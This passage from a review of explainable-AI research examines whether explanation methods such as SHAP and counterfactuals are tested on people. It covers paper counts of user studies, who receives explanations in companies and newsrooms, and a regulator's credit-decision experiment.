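The SHAP scores made the online group feel they understood the model better, but after seeing their test results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before receiving any explanation. Between first seeing the SHAP scores and the end of the study, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating.

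Both groups had learned something, answering an average of 2.85 and 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. But everyone saw the SHAP scores before the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned from the scores or from the predictions. Some of the final drop may reflect disappointment with a hard test. Still, a researcher who stopped after the second rating would have reported only that explanations improved understanding.

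Writing an explanation in their own words made people in the supervised group significantly less confident, but it did not have this effect on the online group, who spent less time on it. Researchers who must rely on ratings could therefore get more realistic ones by collecting them after people have tried to use what they learned and seen how well they did.

### What computed scores can do

Most people can't tell whether an explanation describes a model accurately, because they can't see what the model computes. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. Choosing between those explanations by popularity would have favored the misleading ones.

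Computed tests can catch such explanations, however convincing they sound. Researchers can check whether a counterfactual reverses the decision, or run the scrambling test on a saliency map, without participants. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, treats computed tests as a way to check whether an explanation reflects the model, and tests with people as a way to check whether it is useful.

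Checking whether the decision changes requires less evidence from people than measuring distance or the number of features changed. Those two measures matter mainly as estimates of what a person would find easy to do or understand, and people's choices can show the estimates to be wrong. Measures of faithfulness also have problems. Liedeker and colleagues cite a benchmark called M4, in which common measures of faithfulness for feature attributions correlated only weakly and could rank the same methods differently.

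Computed scores are also cheap and easy to repeat. Liedeker and colleagues paid each participant £2.75, which came to about £5.40 per counterfactual tested. Running every method in Recourse Bench on every dataset and type of model, with 50 cases each time, would produce up to 21,600 counterfactuals. Having people rate them all would cost about £117,000 in participants' pay alone, and any change to a method would require new ratings. It makes more sense for a developer to use computed tests to discard explanations that are false or recommend the impossible, and then pay people to try the few methods that remain.

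## Whom explanations are built and tested for

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant most needs the explanation, but machine-learning researchers invent most of the explanation methods and decide how to test them. In 2017 Miller and colleagues argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. One can check this claim by counting how often researchers test their explanations on people, or by asking companies who sees the explanations they produce.

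### The inmates and the asylum

Miller and colleagues named their argument after Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper blames much bad software on programmers who design it for people like themselves, and he argues that interaction designers should be in charge instead. Miller and colleagues expected explainable AI to go wrong in the same way if the people who understood a model best also decided what counted as a good explanation of it.

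For evidence, Miller and colleagues examined 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Other researchers had suggested the papers, so the team could not pick ones that suited its argument. They excluded a psychology survey and judged five papers to be off topic, which left 17. According to their detailed results, five of the 17 cited research on how people explain things, and only one of those five described an algorithm based on it. Three of the 17 had no method to test. Of the other 14, four, including the paper that introduced LIME, tested their explanations on people.

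Miller and colleagues fairly called their scan "light" and merely illustrative. It covered only 14 papers, so two more with user studies would have raised their share from 29% to 43%. The scan also measured something narrower than the charge, since researchers can ignore psychology and still produce explanations that suit loan applicants. LIME's inventors cited none of the relevant research, but Miller and colleagues praised them for running their own experiments on how people judge explanations.

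### How many papers include tests with people

Later reviewers counted far more papers and got very different answers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

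This figure is almost certainly too low, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. A paper reached the final check only if its abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" and no other test would not have qualified. The 18,254 papers probably also include many with no new explanation to test, such as medical papers whose authors ran SHAP on their own model. Nora Smith, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that it is harder than it sounds to determine whether a paper used human evaluators.

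Suh and colleagues argue that the true share would be only 7% even if their search missed nine out of ten user studies. Other researchers have found many more user studies than they did. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed 97 papers with human evaluations from five years, and *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254 papers, the share would still be only 3.3%.

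Reviewers of papers on a narrower subject report much higher figures. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found user studies in 36 (31%). Some of those studies tested counterfactuals in general, for example with wording the researchers wrote themselves. Only 25 papers tested the method they proposed, and only seven compared it with another method.

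Those seven papers are the source of a misleading statistic. In the abstract of *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) write that researchers have tested only about 7% of counterfactual methods on users, but they later explain that 7% is the share that tested competing methods against each other. Researchers had tested about a quarter of methods on people at all. Keane and colleagues' own abstract puts this share at 21%, which seems to come from dividing the 25 papers by all 117 instead of by the 100 that proposed a method.

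Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 explainability papers from six recent meetings of three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study.

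| Review | Papers counted | What counts as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | Any evaluation with data from people | 29% |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactuals | Any user study | 31% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 that propose a counterfactual method | A user study of that method | 25% |
| Keane and colleagues | The same 100 | A user study comparing it with another method | 7% |
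| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI | A human study found through set phrases | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 on-topic papers that contain those phrases | A human study, confirmed by reading | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | A user study, according to a language model | 11% |

The share of papers with user studies also varies by conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of the papers, although each figure seems to come from only a few dozen papers. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, where they acknowledge that user studies are more common. Their 11% therefore describes the machine-learning community rather than all research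 on explanations.

The language model may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They drew those 25 at random from answers to 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. Because most papers have no user study, even a low error rate could inflate the count. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, nearly half of the 11% would be mistakes.

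These problems make the exact share uncertain, but no plausible correction would show that user studies are the normal way to test a new method. Among papers that propose methods, between a tenth and a quarter seems a better estimate than Suh and colleagues' 0.7%. Keane and colleagues also found that the proportion with user studies was falling as the number of papers on counterfactuals grew.

### What the user studies leave out

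A paper with a user study may still show little about whether its explanations help. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies in the 607 papers they reviewed can't be reproduced, don't discuss their limitations, and have participants and settings unlike the real users and settings. Most also lack either a baseline or a placebo explanation. Without a baseline and a placebo, a researcher can't tell whether the content of an explanation made any difference.

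Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) write in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most studies survey people who saw either no explanation or the researchers' own. Using an assistant that teaches chess, they showed that most explanations make people more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are good or even correct. A new method would therefore usually satisfy people more than no explanation, and researchers need a placebo explanation to tell whether its quality made the difference.

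Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers that did test on people. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or on students standing in for pilots and doctors. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an explanation that contained obvious grammatical errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, adds that researchers often leave out participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI. That makes it hard to tell whom the results apply to.

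Even well-run tests usually come late in the design process. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), few researchers begin by asking users what they need and then design an explanation to provide it. Most start from a research question of their own. Delaney and colleagues similarly complain that studies of counterfactuals treat people as passive recipients of whatever the program generates.

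Delaney and colleagues first asked people to create their own counterfactuals by changing images of handwritten digits and simple drawings that an AI system had misclassified. They then compared these with the output of several standard methods, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Most such methods look for a small change, on the assumption that people find a close counterfactual more plausible. The participants made larger changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the other category. For example, someone explaining why a 4 is not a 9 would presumably redraw the top of the digit rather than alter a few scattered pixels.

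Delaney and colleagues' experiment shows that many methods for images relied on an assumption about people that few researchers had checked. It doesn't prove that people learn more from larger changes, because drawing an explanation is a different task from using one. In the Alien Zoo game, people played better with the closest counterfactuals.

Keane and colleagues found that few researchers committed to an ideal number of features for a counterfactual to change, and that those who did gave numbers from one or two to as many as 30. In the first direct tests, run by a group at the University of Ulm in 2020, people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much higher than those that changed only one. A developer who assumed that fewer changes are always better would therefore have chosen explanations that people rated lower.

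### Who receives explanations at work

Research papers show whom researchers intend explanations for, but companies decide who sees them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice.

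Data scientists in the first group wanted to find out why a model performed badly, but some also needed to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions or to answer complaints. Engineers were the most common audience in the organisations that already used explanations, and mainly used them to check models before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. The explanations went to engineers in five of them and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three, but never to the people the system made decisions about.

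The interviewees gave several reasons for this:

- The explanations often disagreed with the views of experts in the field, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis.
- Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a customer waited.
- Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find.
- Explanations could leak private information.
- Many organisations had never decided what they wanted an explanation to achieve. One scientist recalled that senior managers had promoted explainability strongly, though in some places it became a box to tick.

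One insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced people similar to them, using a method that finds the past cases with the most influence on a prediction. The calculation was too slow to be practical. When the insurer let it run anyway, it kept returning the same highly unusual drivers, who affected the predictions for everyone, so a customer who asked about her premium would have been shown people quite unlike her.

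In lending, one organisation computed Shapley values for financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed them before a model went into use, and loan officers could also see them. Customer-support staff could use them to tell someone, for example, that age accounted for 55% of a decision. The institutions did not routinely show the explanations to borrowers, though the organisation hoped they eventually would. Another organisation used counterfactuals to check applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It hoped to tell applicants how to correct errors, but engineers were the ones using the explanations at the time.

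These interviews are several years old, and members of a non-profit devoted to responsible AI are probably more interested in explanations than most companies. Newer evidence suggests a somewhat wider audience. In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues reported a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. They could name more than one audience:

| Question | Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
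|---|---|---|
| Who were the explanations for? | Machine-learning researchers and practitioners | 21 |
| | Experts in other fields | 17 |
| | Non-experts | 10 |
| What were they for? | Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| | Increasing trust | 20 |
| | Finding faults and improving the model | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 |
| How did respondents check them? | Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 |
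| | A quantitative measure | 12 |
| | A user study | 4 |

Ten of the 34 respondents had non-experts in mind, but only four ran a user study. Fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eighteen chose a method for its ease of use or documentation, and 10 for the quality of the research behind it. Since 24 respondents worked in universities and only six in industry, the survey reflects researchers' projects better than those at banks or hospitals.

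News websites could explain their recommendations to millions of readers. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine personalised their recommendations to some degree. None explicitly reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one product manager thought the engineers "probably use everything".

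Three organisations had instead built internal dashboards for the engineers who can change the system and the editors who have to defend it. The dashboards helped the two groups discuss what the system recommended. At one organisation, the recommender had linked a story about arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate.

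The interviewees had various reasons for not explaining recommendations to readers. One said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others worried about information overload or about provoking complaints. A data scientist thought that few readers would benefit, and that giving readers more control would make it harder for the newsroom to promote stories it considered important. Some teams were interested but had more urgent work to do. Most of these reasons depend on the low stakes of a news recommendation, which a reader can ignore in a way that a borrower can't ignore being refused a loan.

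### People who receive the decision

There is very little research on people who have been refused something by an automated system. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, write that little is known about how explanations help consumers contest wrong decisions. Their experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial services in the UK, is the closest substitute. In it, 8,860 adults imagined that they were applying for credit.

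Each participant saw five applicants' details, the lender's decisions and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal the algorithm had used false information about a debt, in another it had relied on a single feature, and in the third it had ignored the applicant's income of £280,000.

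The researchers compared four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second showed only the features the algorithm had used and how important they were. The third gave both kinds of information for those features, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the simplest explanation and, for the other three, the difference from it in percentage points.

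| Outcome | Available data | Important features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
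| Felt able to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident and could name its most important feature, but they were worse at noticing when its reasoning was poor. The clearest evidence comes from the last two groups, whose explanations differed only in whether they included the decision rule. Adding the rule made people 2 to 12 points less likely to challenge the wrongful refusals. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense, and that longer explanations make errors harder to spot.

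Another possible reason the simplest explanation helped is that it listed the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, while the others left out features the algorithm had ignored. A lender that explains only what its model used may hide that the model overlooked something important.

The results give reason to doubt that fuller explanations help people contest decisions, which is the main purpose of the European right to an explanation. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four was better than none. The researchers didn't test counterfactuals. They also built the algorithm and its errors themselves, and the participants had no real loans at stake.

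According to PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, nearly two-thirds of 2,199 cardholders surveyed for an October 2025 report had little or no understanding of how card companies decide whether to raise a credit limit. A third said at least one decision in the past three years had felt unfair. The survey measured how people felt but did not test whether a better explanation would help. A lender could test this by sending applicants different versions of its refusal notice and seeing which ones led people to correct errors or reapply successfully.

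### The case for the developers

The charge is weaker if developers are the intended users. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that used heatmaps to examine models of drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was using the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. An explanation that leads to a better model can benefit drivers who never see it. But the watermark experiments showed that a heatmap can highlight a conspicuous area whether or not the model relies on it, so engineers should confirm such findings with another test.

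Researchers could test explanations on engineers as well. Kareem and colleagues cite work by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often trusted explanation tools too much and misused them. A researcher who builds a debugging tool can't assume it works because other researchers like it. Many projects also have wider aims. Twenty of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey wanted to increase trust, which requires some evidence about the people whose trust they wanted.

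Miller and colleagues themselves say that not every paper needs a user study, and they accept computed tests as valid evaluation, especially early in a method's development. Other researchers may also test a method on people later. DiCE's inventors did not, but Ibrahim and colleagues and Kölmel and colleagues later did. Reviewers who count papers would still record the original paper as untested. The share of widely used methods that somebody has tried on people is therefore probably higher than the share of papers with user studies. Most methods that never become popular will not be tested on people later, but fewer people will rely on them.

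Machine-learning researchers could reasonably invent explanation methods and leave the testing to HCI researchers, who have the skills for it, but this works only if the results reach the inventors. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that HCI researchers routinely ask what a user will do with an explanation, but that machine-learning papers often omit this question.

Practitioners also report that explanations help them. Of the 34 people surveyed, 15 said explanations had helped significantly with their goals and 11 said moderately (76.5% combined). Only one said they had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct. All nine respondents who used only interpretable models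 also reported at least moderate help, so the survey provides no evidence that post-hoc methods are more useful than interpretable models. It does show that many of the people who build and study AI systems find explanations worth the effort, which is compatible with the criticism that researchers build explanations for people like themselves.

A broader defence is that useful methods often come before the theory. Deep learning, for example, made real progress through years of trial and error. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see whether a new method made more accurate predictions, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. They propose creating one for each task. Researchers would first test whether a computed score predicts how well people perform a specific task, such as finding a model's faults, when given an explanation.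 If it does, developers could use the score to compare later methods for that task at much lower cost, though they would still need some tests with people.
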